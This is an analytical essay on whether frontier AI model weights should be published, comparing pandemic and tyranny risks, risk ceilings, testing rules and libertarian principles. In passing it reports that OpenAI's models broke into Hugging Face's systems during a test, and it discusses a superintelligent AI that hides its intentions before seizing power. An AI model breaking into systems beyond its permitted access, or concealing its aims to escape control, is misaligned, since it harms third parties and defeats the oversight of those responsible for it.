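Let q be the yearly probability that a company or government uses its control of AI to do something as bad as a pandemic, and d the share of that risk that publishing weights would remove. Openness then reduces the yearly risk by d × q. Two people could agree that q is 1%, while one puts d at 0.5 and the other at 0.01. The first expects openness to cut the yearly risk by half a percentage point, and the second by one hundredth of a point. Their estimates differ fiftyfold even though they agree about how trustworthy companies and governments are. The remedies in the coups paper suggest a view that q is worrying but that most of the protection should come from measures other than publishing weights.

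Other people do disagree about q, and this year's events haven't settled the disagreement. Someone who trusts American institutions can point out that the order against Fable 5 lasted under three weeks, and that a judge struck down one of the two designations. Someone who doesn't can answer that the government never explained the order, and that another court upheld the second designation. Both are predicting how officials will behave when models are more powerful and abuse is more tempting, and a few months of conduct are weak evidence for that.

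Both sides scrutinize some risks more closely than others, which widens their disagreement. The signatories of the July letter wanted proof of harm before any restriction, yet their warning about concentrated power was mostly a forecast. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* says that the greater risk from open models now is what government restriction would do to innovation and liberty. That comparison needs an estimate of both risks. Safety advocates' evidence is also uneven. Researchers ran an eight-week laboratory trial to learn whether AI helps novices with biology, but nobody has made a comparable effort to estimate how often a government with the power to block models would misuse that power. Amodei proposed compulsory testing less than a month after regaining access to models that the government had made him switch off. He can say that a statutory process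 would prevent a repeat, but that relies on a forecast that officials would follow the process.

Some of this difference is understandable, because researchers can randomly assign novices to use AI or not, and can't run such experiments on governments. But demanding numbers then favours the danger that is easier to measure, even if the other is larger. Applying the letter's standard to both dangers doesn't settle much either. If Anthropic's account is right, a government has wrongly switched off a model, whereas no epidemic has a known link to AI. But that outage did little harm compared with a pandemic, and no AI-enabled coup has happened.

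Each person can be asked to estimate the risk of tyranny in the same way as the risk of an epidemic. The open-weight advocate in the exchange test believed that keeping models closed added 0.045 to the yearly probability of a tyranny that kills a million people. Over ten years, that implies at least a 37% chance of such a tyranny, a much bolder claim than the experts' 1.5% a year for an epidemic. If he dismisses their figure as guesswork, he can't rely on his own. The safety advocate's figure of 0.0001 adds about one chance in 1,000 over ten years. If she also thinks an AI-enabled coup is a serious danger, she has to explain why open weights would do almost nothing to prevent it. Some open-weight advocates would distrust gatekeepers even if both estimates were low, so their position doesn't rest mainly on the forecast.

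## Is there a level of risk that both sides would accept?

Suppose the open-weight advocate and the safety advocate from the exchange test came to agree on the probability that publishing a model would cause a pandemic. Even if they also agreed on every other number, they could still disagree about whether to publish, because they might use different rules to decide whether that probability was too high. They could weigh the expected harm against the expected benefit. They could set a ceiling and refuse any release above it, whatever the benefits. Or, because nobody can undo a release of weights, they could forbid it until someone had shown that the model was safe.

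### Weighing harm against benefit

Both people in case one of the exchange test weighed harm against benefit. Their break-even probabilities were 0.001 and 0.005, so neither would object to a model that added less than 0.001 to the yearly probability of a pandemic. But the acceptable level rises with the benefits, so they have to agree on how much a model's benefits are worth.

According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), maritime regulators faced the same problem. They used aviation as their standard because it has good statistics and an excellent safety record. They estimated aviation's benefits from company revenues, calculated the benefit to society per death, and applied the same ratio to shipping. Koessler and colleagues warn that revenue would leave out many benefits of AI, such as fundamental scientific advances. It would leave out even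 more of the benefits of open weights, because people who download a model usually pay its publisher nothing. By this method, a free model that thousands of laboratories use might appear to be worth less than a closed one with a few hundred paying customers.

### Ceilings from other industries

A ceiling is the highest probability of a given harm that a regulator or company will allow. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that AI companies did not appear to have clear limits of this kind. Some had instead named abilities, such as help with making biological weapons, that would trigger extra safeguards. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), who work at the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Zhipu (Z.AI), report in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. Anyone who wants a number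 can borrow one from another industry. Koessler and colleagues collected several, though they did not propose one for AI.

| Activity | Harm | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear plants | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
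| UK transport of dangerous substances | 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 a year, acceptable at 1 in a million |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in a billion a year, acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |
| Dutch nuclear industry | 10 × N deaths | 1 in 100,000, divided by N², a year |

The choice of ceiling can matter more than the estimate of risk. Many regulators limit each person's yearly risk of death from an activity to one in a million. A pandemic that killed a million of the world's roughly 8 billion people would kill one person in 8,000, so

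yearly risk to each person = p / 8,000,

where p is the yearly probability of the pandemic. The safety advocate's estimate of 0.01 gives 1.25 in a million, slightly over the limit. The open-weight advocate's estimate of 0.0001 gives 1.25 in 100 million, well under it. If both accepted this ceiling, their verdicts would differ only because their estimates did, and exchanging estimates would reverse them.

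The Dutch formula leads to a different result because it lowers the acceptable probability a hundredfold for every tenfold increase in deaths, reflecting a special aversion to large accidents. For a million deaths, the ceiling is one in a million billion. Both advocates' estimates are billions of times higher than that, so the risk would be unacceptable whichever estimate they used. Dutch regulators wrote the formula for nuclear accidents, and a pandemic is far from that intended use. But someone who thinks a society should be especially careful about its largest disasters has no obvious reason to apply that principle only to nuclear accidents.

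These ceilings are a limited guide to AI. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators appear to have copied them from other industries or countries, and that few had systematically compared costs with benefits. The researchers think AI may need that comparison, because its benefits may be unlike those of any other industry. A ceiling can still reflect benefits if regulators weigh them when setting it but not when applying it. Fixing the number first prevents a company from deciding, after seeing its own results, that the risk was acceptable all along. The company still has a reason to underestimate the risk. To make this harder, regulators could require it to ask separate assessors about each step of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it.

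A risk ceiling also has to specify which events it covers. American regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers of a rocket launch, and later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. A ceiling of one in 100,000 for each open-weight release would allow ten releases to add up to one in 10,000. Safety advocates who care about the total risk would need a ceiling on that total, but no single developer can observe it.

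Many industries use two risk thresholds. An activity may not go ahead if its risk is above the higher one, and it needs no further precautions if its risk is below the lower one. Between them, the operator must reduce the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Tse and colleagues propose a similar scheme for open weights, but without numbers. A developer publishes a model in the green zone, where the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards, and suspends the release of a model in the red zone. It offers restricted access to a model in the yellow zone, for example to vetted researchers or through an interface, while it evaluates whether to publish.

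Open and closed models differ most in the yellow zone, because a developer who publishes weights can't screen customers or filter requests. Tse and colleagues therefore want open models to count as dangerous at a lower level of ability. They would set that level by judging how capable the model is, who could misuse it, where people would run it, and how well society could cope. Two evaluators could easily judge these factors differently.

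Zhipu's release of its GLM-5.3 model followed this pattern, according to the framework that its staff helped write. Citing the risk of misuse, the company first let vetted security partners evaluate the model, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. So one major open-weight developer has accepted tests before release, at least when it runs them itself.

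### What the public would accept

Surveys have asked the public related questions. *Support for AI Development* (2024) asked respondents how willing they were to take risks in general, on a scale from 0 to 10. Each extra point was associated with a rise of about 0.2 in agreement that AI development should continue. This suggests that risk tolerance affects people's views of AI, but the question did not ask how much danger from AI they would accept. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction within a decade or two, and whether AI progress should speed up, continue, slow down or pause indefinitely. Someone who wants progress to slow down may think the risk is large or may be unwilling to accept even a small one, and that answer alone does not show which.

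A question about acceptable risk would also need a finer scale than the extinction question, which used a slider with steps of 1%. One step is 10,000 times the yearly risk limit of one in a million that many regulators apply to individuals. Respondents who would tolerate a risk of one in 10,000 would have to choose zero, the same answer as those who would tolerate none.

### The claim that no risk is tolerable

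The safety advocates behind the most prominent recent proposals would accept some risk, though open-weight advocates sometimes argue as if their opponents would accept none. Amodei would exempt less capable models from testing. Alexander is prepared to accept some deaths and billions of dollars in damage. In *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) want developers to open advanced models only on credible evidence that they can "effectively" mitigate the risks. That condition is demanding but leaves room for some remaining risk.

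Anyone who did hold the claim would also have to oppose closed models, because a company that deploys any frontier model accepts some risk, as Koessler and colleagues point out. Thieves can steal a closed model's weights, users can get past its safeguards, and the models that attacked Hugging Face in July were closed.

A risk limit that many regulators already use could rule out much of the AI industry, even on sceptics' estimates. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which sceptics put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.001 and a concerned group put it at 0.25. The concerned group's figure was for extinction by 2100. If the sceptics' figure covers the same period, and the risk is spread evenly over about 75 years, it comes to roughly 13 in a million a year. Since extinction would kill everyone, that is also each person's yearly risk, and it is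 13 times the limit that many regulators use for individuals. The estimate covers all AI, so anyone who applied that limit to it would have a reason to stop the leading closed laboratories, whatever happened to open weights. That position is coherent, and close to that of activists who want to pause AI development, but it isn't an argument for treating open models differently.

A narrower version of the claim is that nobody may publish weights if doing so adds any risk of catastrophe. This version does single out open models, but it fails if withholding the weights adds a different risk. The open-weight advocate who feared tyranny believed that keeping models closed made a catastrophe more likely. If no benefit can justify any added chance of catastrophe, both people should choose the option with the lower total chance, which again requires them to compare forecasts of pandemics and tyranny.

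### The value of waiting

A developer who withholds a model's weights can publish them later, but can't recall them once they are published. This matters when a release might be harmful and the developer could learn more by waiting. It doesn't justify forbidding every release until someone proves it safe, because the weights of a weak model that only corrects spelling can't be recalled either.

An example with invented numbers shows how much it can matter. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being safe, in which case publishing it would bring benefits worth 100, and a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case publishing it would do net harm of 500. Six months of testing would show which it is, but the delay would reduce the benefits by 10. Suppose the developer of a closed model could instead launch at once and withdraw the model if it proved dangerous, after it had done harm of 25.

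| Decision | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 | 40 |
| Test, then publish only if safe | 0.9 × 90 | 81 |
| Launch as a closed model now, withdraw if dangerous | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 25 | 87.5 |

Publishing at once has a positive expected value, so a person who only weighed harm against benefit might approve it, but testing first is worth about twice as much. If the developer launched the model as a closed one, launching now would be best, because the developer could correct a mistake. The same person, with the same probabilities and values, would then require tests before an open release but not before a closed one. Amodei wants tests for both. On these numbers, he would be right about closed models only if a dangerous one could do harm of more than 90 before its developer withdrew it, which is possible if the harm is a pandemic.

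Waiting to publish is better when

p × L > (1 − p) × D,

where p is the probability that the model is dangerous, L is the harm it would then do, and D is the benefit that the delay would destroy if the model is safe. With p at 0.1 and L at 500, waiting is worthwhile as long as D is below about 56. The formula assumes that the test gives a correct answer. If six months of testing revealed nothing, the developer would face the same choice as before with fewer benefits left.

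Open-weight advocates have good reasons to think that D is often large. A developer can release a withheld model later, but some losses from the delay are permanent. A later release won't save a patient who died because a drug came a year late, or undo the theft of a company's data while it waited for a defensive tool. Models also go out of date within months, so a delay may use up much of a model's useful life. Microsoft's letter warns that restrictions would "drive innovation overseas", and customers who have built their products on a Chinese model may not come back. Restrictions can also be hard to undo, because the officials who enforce them and the companies they protect may want to keep them.

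L can also be smaller than it looks. If a comparable model is already available, withholding this one prevents little of the harm. Release may also let outside researchers find a danger that the developer missed. Giving access only to vetted researchers keeps part of that benefit and still lets the developer stop, but it doesn't help a start-up or hospital that wanted the model for its own work.

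### Who has to prove what

The signatories would let developers publish models until harms were demonstrated, but Amodei would require tests first. Rudner's argument implies that two people could agree on how dangerous a model is likely to be and how good the tests are, and still disagree on which rule to adopt.

Suppose an open-weight advocate and a safety advocate both believe that one in ten new open-weight models would be dangerous. A test detects 80% of dangerous models but wrongly fails 20% of safe ones. By Bayes' rule, a model that passes has a 2.7% chance of being dangerous, and one that fails has a 31% chance. The open-weight advocate would restrict a model only if it were more likely than not to be dangerous, so he would release both. The safety advocate would allow release only if the chance were below 1%, so she would release neither. The test gives them the same information but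 doesn't change either decision.

A better test might detect 99% of dangerous models and wrongly fail 2% of safe ones. A model that passed it would have a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, and one that failed would have an 85% chance. Both people would then publish the model that passed and restrict the one that failed. The burden of proof matters when the evidence is inconclusive, so it matters less as tests improve. The gap between computer and laboratory results suggests that tests of biological ability are not yet close to this standard.

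A single probability can also hide how inconclusive the evidence is. Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the example of a die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank. Someone might reasonably put the probability of rolling a star at one in three. But only one side in six is known to have a star, and as many as four in six could have one. Lohn calls the first fraction Belief and the second Plausibility. The gap between them measures ignorance about the three unseen sides.

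Lohn doesn't discuss rules for publishing weights, but his two measures fit the two sides of this dispute. Belief fits the person who wants demonstrated harm before any restriction, and Plausibility the person who wants a model shown to be safe. Lohn shows that the concerned group's figure of 0.25 could mean 25% certainty of extinction and 75% certainty of survival, or almost complete ignorance with slightly more evidence for survival than for extinction. A limit on probability would treat both cases the same, although further research could change the estimate far more easily in the second.

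The rules also put the burden of finding out whether a model is dangerous on different people. Before release, only the developer can test the model or let others test it. If testing is not required, the evidence may come from people the model has harmed. Özcan and colleagues argue that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety, and that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. But compulsory tests are easier for a rich company to pay for. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks and other critics fear regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. Sacks has also accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants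 a DMV for AI* (2026) replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Amodei's exemption for start-ups and universities would answer part of the objection, but it would not help a small company that trains a very capable model.

Open-weight advocates can also object that nobody can prove a model harmless. If a regulator demands certainty, no model will pass, and a testing rule becomes a ban. Safety advocates can avoid this by saying in advance what result would satisfy them. Their opponents could be asked to say in return what result, short of an actual attack, they would count as a demonstrated harm. Some sceptics of extreme AI risk might agree to such an exchange. Two writers in Breakthrough Journal think it unlikely that AI will soon act on its own motives, but accept that governments and criminals could use it to do terrible damage. They expect the necessary measures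 to be less sweeping than either those who predict catastrophe or their critics suppose.

### Waiting for a smaller disaster

Alexander would also wait for harm, but he expects it to come. He argues in Astral Codex Ten that the public hates paying to prepare for a disaster but demands drastic action after one, citing the September 11 attacks, Covid-19 and the attack on Hugging Face. Safety advocates have limited influence, and supporters of open weights are numerous and sure they are right, so he expects a campaign for early restrictions to use up that influence and fail. He would therefore campaign early only against dangers for which the first warning would come too late.

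He thinks criminal misuse of open models will give enough warning, because hackers will do billions of dollars of damage and governments will respond long before the internet collapses. He finds bioterrorism more frightening, but notes that the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list killed no one. He argues that AI will make bioterrorists twice as effective before it makes them 1,000 times more effective, so the first sign might be an anthrax letter campaign that kills two people instead of one. He expects the government to panic at that point and ban everything.

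He makes an exception for a superintelligent AI that tries to take power. Like Japan before Pearl Harbor, it would hide its intentions until it was ready to strike, but it would be less likely than Japan to miscalculate. Preparing a defence might also take years of research. He doesn't treat this as a reason to restrict open weights now. He argues that if companies learn to control their own models, they will have time to prepare before open models catch up, and if they don't, the danger will come from closed models first. Tse and colleagues also leave loss of control off their list of risks from open release, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse.

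His first premise has some support from this year's events. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, American lawmakers proposed a law requiring a "kill switch" for AI models, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026). But the White House framework that followed in August was voluntary and left out open-weight models. Nobody died in the attack, so it may be too small to test his theory. The episode does show that a warning can come from a closed model, and that the remedy lawmakers propose may not work on weights people have already downloaded.

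Alexander says the strongest objection to his argument is that bioterrorism is rare and AI progress is fast, so there may be no attacks at all between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. A rough calculation shows how much depends on speed. Going from 2 times to about 1,000 times takes nine doublings. If attempts come at random at a steady rate, then

P(at least one attempt) = 1 − e^(−rate × time).

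Suppose there is one attempt every two years on average. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. If terrorists' effectiveness doubled at that rate, the nine doublings would take about four years, and the chance of at least one attempt in that time would be 87%. If it doubled every month, they would take nine months, and the chance would be 31%. Task length is a poor stand-in for terrorists' effectiveness, but the comparison shows why people who expect much faster progress are less confident of getting a warning.

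Alexander replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly. If there were two attempts a year, the chance of at least one in nine months would rise to 78%. He also thinks hacking alone will get people's attention. That may be true, but a government that reacts to hacking could restrict models for their hacking skills but not for their biological ability.

The warning may also come late. Koessler and colleagues note that developing a biological weapon may take several years. If a group starts work with today's open model and attacks in two years, and capability doubles every 5.5 months, the newest models will be about 20 times more capable by the time anyone sees the warning. Many of them will already be on private computers, where a ban can't reach them. Attackers' effectiveness may also jump instead of rising smoothly. Anthrax doesn't spread from person to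 person, so an attacker who becomes twice as good at using it may kill twice as many people, but one who first manages to release a contagious pathogen may go from causing no deaths to causing a great many.

Alexander accepts that his plan could go wrong. He thinks that supporters of open weights have a point about freedom, that defenders might unexpectedly succeed, and that finding out would do little harm. Whether the harm would be small depends on how far capable models have spread before the first disaster. A safety advocate with a fixed limit on acceptable risk could agree with all his forecasts and still reject the plan, because following it means accepting a small disaster to get a warning.

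## Which commitments would hold whatever the estimates showed?

Many people on both sides say they are defending a principle as well as a forecast. Open-weight advocates speak of freedom, ownership and rights, and safety advocates speak of a duty not to endanger strangers. But people also defend principles by their effects, so evidence might still change their minds. One way to test this is to suppose that the evidence went against them. Would an open-weight advocate still oppose restrictions if the companies and governments controlling closed models proved trustworthy, and if open models proved to help attackers a great deal? Would a safety advocate still want restrictions if open models gave attackers almost no help? Few people have answered these questions directly, but several have written enough to suggest an answer.

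### Users who control their own software

Richard Stallman, who began the free software movement in 1983, calls a program free if users may run it for any purpose, study and change it, copy it, and share their changed versions. In *Free Software Is Even More Important Now*, he writes that any other kind of program gives its developer power over its users, which is "unjust in itself". He adds that this power tempts developers to spy on their users or restrict them, and points to a list of about 600 such features. Good behaviour by developers would refute the second claim but not the first, because they would still have "power that no one should have". He also objects to the word "advantages", which he thinks is too weak for something like freedom.

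An essay on the GNU Project's website, which promotes the same movement, goes further. It compares American limits on copying software, which are for profit, with Soviet control of information, which was political. It argues that this difference in motive doesn't matter, because any attempt to block sharing leads to equally harsh methods. That is a prediction, and it could be wrong about a rule that applied only to the few developers able to train a frontier model.

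Stallman's writing is less clear about what he would say if open models proved dangerous. In *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, he argues that a software licence must not forbid even horrible uses. He compares a program to a pen, which someone might use to write orders to torture a dissident. He says that a state that tortures people would ignore the licence, and that such conditions would be wrong even if they worked. But he is discussing licences, not laws, and he accepts that fraud remains a crime whatever software the fraudster uses. The essay does not discuss a program that could help someone kill a million people, or a law against publishing one. When the Free Software Foundation rejected "responsible AI" licences in April 2026, it said that software freedom "must be defended, not denied", according to Slashdot, but that statement was also about licences.

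Stallman's principle differs from the open-weight position more than it seems to. He says that someone who keeps a program private mistreats nobody, so a developer who decides that its model is too dangerous to publish has done no wrong. He also says programmers needn't write features that might serve purposes they dislike, which would allow a developer to leave dangerous biology out of a model's training. But he thinks that doing people's computing for them on a company's server is as unjust as giving them a program they can't change. By that standard, a closed model run as a service is objectionable even if it is safe and well run.

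Published weights don't meet the standard either. FOSS Force reports that the Free Software Foundation doesn't consider a machine-learning application free unless its training data is free too. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) explains that without the data, users can adjust Meta's Llama model but can't rebuild it. They therefore depend on Meta for the next version. Llama's licence also forbade some uses and excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users. A follower of Stallman would reject all of these conditions, so the free software movement's principle gives only partial support to the models that open-weight advocates defend.

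### The right to compute

The movement for a "right to compute" is mainly concerned with the power of governments. Montana passed the world's first such law in 2025, according to the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America*. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) bases the right on the state constitution's protections for property and free expression. It defines computational resources to include algorithms and machine learning, so it probably covers AI models. It protects private ownership and lawful use of those resources, which fits a person running a downloaded model better than a developer who wants to publish one.

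The right has an exception for restrictions "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The interest has to be of the highest order in protecting the public, and the government must have no less restrictive way to serve it. The act's examples include preventing fraud and harmful deepfakes. They don't include biological weapons, but the list is open-ended, and the preamble acknowledges fears that some uses of powerful computing could endanger public health. An earlier draft allowed restrictions only for public health or safety, but Montana legislators dropped that limit, so the state can cite other interests too.

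The Montana right would therefore yield if open models proved dangerous enough and nothing milder than a restriction would work. Its supporters have written into law a burden of proof that resembles the one in the July open-weights letter. Whether something milder would work is a factual question. If screening orders for synthetic DNA would stop as many attacks as restricting models, the state would have to screen the orders instead. 1a3orn made this argument about blockers in *Propaganda or Science*. The government would have to meet the law's test whether or not its officials were honest.

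The act's practical reach is small. It binds only state and local government and doesn't override federal law, so it wouldn't have prevented the federal order that shut down Claude Fable 5. It also doesn't stop a company from refusing to serve a customer.

Some people defend the same freedom by pointing to history. Reason's *China has become an excuse to crack down on AI freedom* (2026) describes how the US government tried in the early 1990s to classify encryption as military technology and stop Americans from "exporting" it over the internet. This precedent is a reason to doubt officials who call software a weapon, but it isn't strong evidence that they are wrong about a particular model, because encryption mainly hides information, while a model might teach someone to make a virus.

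### Openness as a norm of science

Scientists publish their methods so that others can check and extend them, and some open-weight advocates want AI developers to do the same. The July letter, as quoted by Willison, appeals to "a long tradition" of learning from and improving existing technologies. It adds that this tradition has helped drive innovation, so the signatories defend the tradition at least partly by its results.

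In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (July 2023), Jeremy Howard of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai compared free access to AI with the Enlightenment decision to trust ordinary people with education and the vote. He writes that the open-source movement regards sharing as a moral good, and asks, "When all can benefit, why restrict value to a few?" In asking this, he assumes that sharing benefits everyone, which safety advocates doubt.

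Howard doesn't appear to think the norm of openness is absolute. He praises the recommendations of *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, one of which is that AI researchers should let the danger of misuse influence their priorities and norms. Biosecurity researchers already follow a similar rule when they withhold findings that might help an attacker. People who accept such a rule agree that openness has exceptions, but they still have to decide how dangerous a result must be before they withhold it.

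The scientific norm also favours publishing more than a model's weights. Nobel and colleagues note that outsiders can find a bias in a model but can't trace its cause with confidence without seeing the training data. They add that withholding the data may make misuse less likely, because the model is then harder to build on. Someone who valued openness only as part of science would therefore have reason to be dissatisfied with a typical open-weight release, while someone worried about misuse might prefer that release to a fully open one.

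### Distrust of gatekeepers

Howard's main argument is that insisting on a guarantee that AI models are safe would concentrate power dangerously. He was replying to a white paper, partly written by people connected to OpenAI and Google, that proposed safety standards for the most capable models and possibly licences to develop them. He argues that a model is a general-purpose tool like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that it will never cause harm. A regulator who insists on a guarantee must keep the public away from the model itself and let them use only a narrow service based on it. The few people with full access would then have far more power than everyone else. Others would get the same access by theft or bribery, by taking jobs at the right companies, or by spending about $100 million to train their own model. Howard concludes that such a gap in power could destroy society,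 because large gaps have historically led to violence and the subjugation of whole societies.

He thinks that if AI stops improving before it could destroy society, licensing will be unnecessary and may protect some large companies from competition, which he calls a shame "but we can live with it". He objects more strongly to licensing if AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, the case that most worries safety advocates, because he thinks it will make the danger worse.

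This has an odd effect on the exchange test. Let p be the yearly probability that publishing a model leads to a catastrophe caused by an attacker, and q the yearly probability that withholding it leads to an equally bad one caused by a gatekeeper. Someone who cares only about avoiding catastrophe will favour release when

q > p.

If a more capable model doubles both probabilities, q is still larger than p and the verdict stays the same. Someone who tested Howard's position by replacing only his estimate of p might therefore think it rests on a value, when it rests on a forecast that the dangers of release and of control grow together. Evidence would change his mind only if it raised p relative to q.

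Howard also doubts that gatekeepers can stay trustworthy. He expects organisations that begin with good intentions to end up run by people who are experts at chasing profits. David Friedberg, a co-host of the *All-In* podcast, made a broader claim in November. He said that groups with the power to control what others may see and do "don't intend to be tyrannical", but that every one of them becomes so because its members think they are right (Freedom Bunker's *It’ll Mean That You’re Not Retarded* (2026)). This is a prediction, though people can hold it as firmly as a principle. Someone who believes that all gatekeepers eventually become tyrants can dismiss a good record as too short. Decent conduct could still count as evidence against the belief, but it might have to last for decades.

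Despite their distrust, neither man would tolerate every use of AI. Friedberg would let the state punish people for what they do with software. That works reasonably well for fraud, but it can't undo a pandemic or deter an attacker who expects to die. Howard would regulate dangerous applications, require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and protect the infrastructure itself. He says that if laboratory DNA printers could make a dangerous pathogen, securing all of them would be a big job but much less invasive than restricting all the world's computers. He also says that the maker of a general tool is usually liable for what others do with it only if the maker was negligent or clearly and directly contributed. If uplift proved large, a developer who had measured it and published the weights anyway might well be negligent, so Howard's own rule could justify penalties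 for some releases.

Howard argued that a model can't cause harm without being used, so developing one can't be a harmful activity. That factual claim became harder to defend in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. He could answer that testing a model is a way of using it, but then rules on use would have to apply inside the laboratories that develop models, which is much of what he wanted to avoid.

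Other distrust of gatekeepers is narrower. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, published on the technology site Techdirt, Masnick (2026) notes that Anthropic has never released an open-weight model and doubts its explanation for not signing the letter. The company could weaken that suspicion by releasing such a model. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argue in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that, judging by history, the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. Historians could dispute that claim about the past.

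The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defends open models but says that open or closed is "not inherently better or worse", and it objects to government favouring one over the other. It sees restriction as the greater risk "right now", so new evidence about security could change its judgement. The Manhattan Institute also wants more American open models, but it already makes release conditional on evidence. It would protect AI companies from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. In return, the companies would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations.

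Alex Gladstein, who has spent two years helping activists use AI through the Human Rights Foundation, argues in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026) that trustworthy companies might not be enough. He imagines a dissident in Iran, India or Thailand planning a protest overnight. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company receives her questions, which a government can demand and a spy or rogue employee can steal. These dangers remain even if the company is honest, because she must also trust every government that could put pressure on it. Gladstein is committed to protecting her privacy and safety, and he considers open weights the only available way to do so.

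A safety advocate could meet much of his demand. The dissident needs a private model, but perhaps not one able to help someone design a virus, and Amodei would exempt less capable models from testing. Gladstein admits that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the assistants that activists need. It is a technical question whether models strong enough to run them are more capable than safety advocates would allow, and the answer will change as models improve.

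### Imposing risk on people who have not agreed

The safety side's closest thing to an absolute principle is that nobody may expose strangers to a catastrophe without their consent. Most of the people whom a pandemic would kill have no say in whether a developer publishes a model. The philosopher Robert Nozick, whom many libertarians admire for his defence of individual rights, took this kind of complaint seriously. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asks when it is permissible to "cross a boundary", meaning to do something to a person that would violate their rights if they hadn't agreed to it.

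One possible answer is that people may cross boundaries if they compensate their victims. Nozick objects that some acts frighten everyone even when compensation is certain, and that some injuries can't be compensated. Punishing every crossing the victim didn't agree to would instead make ordinary life insecure, because people could never be sure of avoiding punishment for accidents.

Risk makes the problem harder, since an act may be very unlikely to hurt anyone. Nozick asks how small a probability of a rights violation is itself a rights violation. Perhaps the limit should be lower for graver harms, so that an act violates a person's rights when

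probability of harm × size of harm ≥ a fixed value.

But he can't find a principled value for the limit. Many defenders of natural rights think that stealing even a penny violates someone's rights, so they have no minimum harm to use.

The pandemic example shows how strict a limit of one penny would be. If a life is worth $10 million, the individual risks worked out earlier give each person an expected harm of $12.50 a year on the safety advocate's estimate and 12.5 cents on the open-weight advocate's. Both exceed a penny, so the limit would forbid release on either estimate. It would also forbid trains and mines, which endanger passers-by. Nozick observes that society permits these but would forbid an equally risky game of compulsory Russian roulette, because the game isn't valuable enough. So a theory that was supposed to be about rights also relies on a judgement about benefits.

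Nozick considers three rules for risky acts: prohibit them, allow them if the person responsible compensates those actually harmed, or allow them if that person compensates everyone exposed to the risk. Compensating actual victims is close to the liability for catastrophes that Gopal and colleagues proposed. But a million deaths at $10 million each would cost $10 trillion, more than any developer could pay, and the dead couldn't receive the money. Compensating everyone at risk would cost $100 billion a year on the safety advocate's estimate and $1 billion on the open-weight advocate's. Nozick thinks this would take an enormous amount of paperwork, but it would require a developer to know the probability of a catastrophe before deciding whether the model was worth publishing.

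Nozick also discusses Charles Fried's suggestion that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks, because each gains the freedom to take risks in return. An open-weight advocate could say that publishing a model is part of this bargain, since everyone may use it. Nozick objects that some people get no comparable benefit, such as children who die before they can impose risks on anyone else. People who never use AI are in a similar position, unless the model helps them indirectly, for example through a new medicine.

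Nozick noticed that many acts, each too unlikely to cause harm to worry anyone, may together be frightening. He thought banning all of them would be too strict, but he had no good way to decide which to allow without a central authority. A series of open-weight releases with small marginal risks raises the same problem, and many open-weight advocates distrust that kind of gatekeeper.

His theory may also require something of safety advocates. He argues that the dominant protection agency in a society without a state is permitted to stop others from enforcing their own rights, because private enforcement puts everyone else at great risk. But the agency must compensate the people it stops, according to the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023). By the same reasoning, a government that banned a release might owe something to the people who would have used the model, such as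 cheap access to a closed one. That might satisfy a small business but not Gladstein's dissident. Not all libertarians accept the argument, and Warren's *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State* (2026) contends that it fails at every step.

If uplift proved negligible, the duty not to impose risk would rarely forbid release. Only someone who allowed no added risk would still object, and Nozick's examples of trains and mines show how hard it is to live by that rule. In his July statement on Anthropic's website, Amodei left it to tests to determine how dangerous open models are. Tests showing little uplift would remove one of his objections, but he would still require the tests, which also cover cyberattacks and the risk that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend.

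Some safety advocates don't base their case on uplift. Howard mentions Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety, who proposed airstrikes on unauthorised data centres. Evidence that AI doesn't help terrorists would do little to reassure people who fear that AI itself will seize control. But they are also making a forecast, about a different event, and their fear applies to closed models as well.

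### The special weight of extinction

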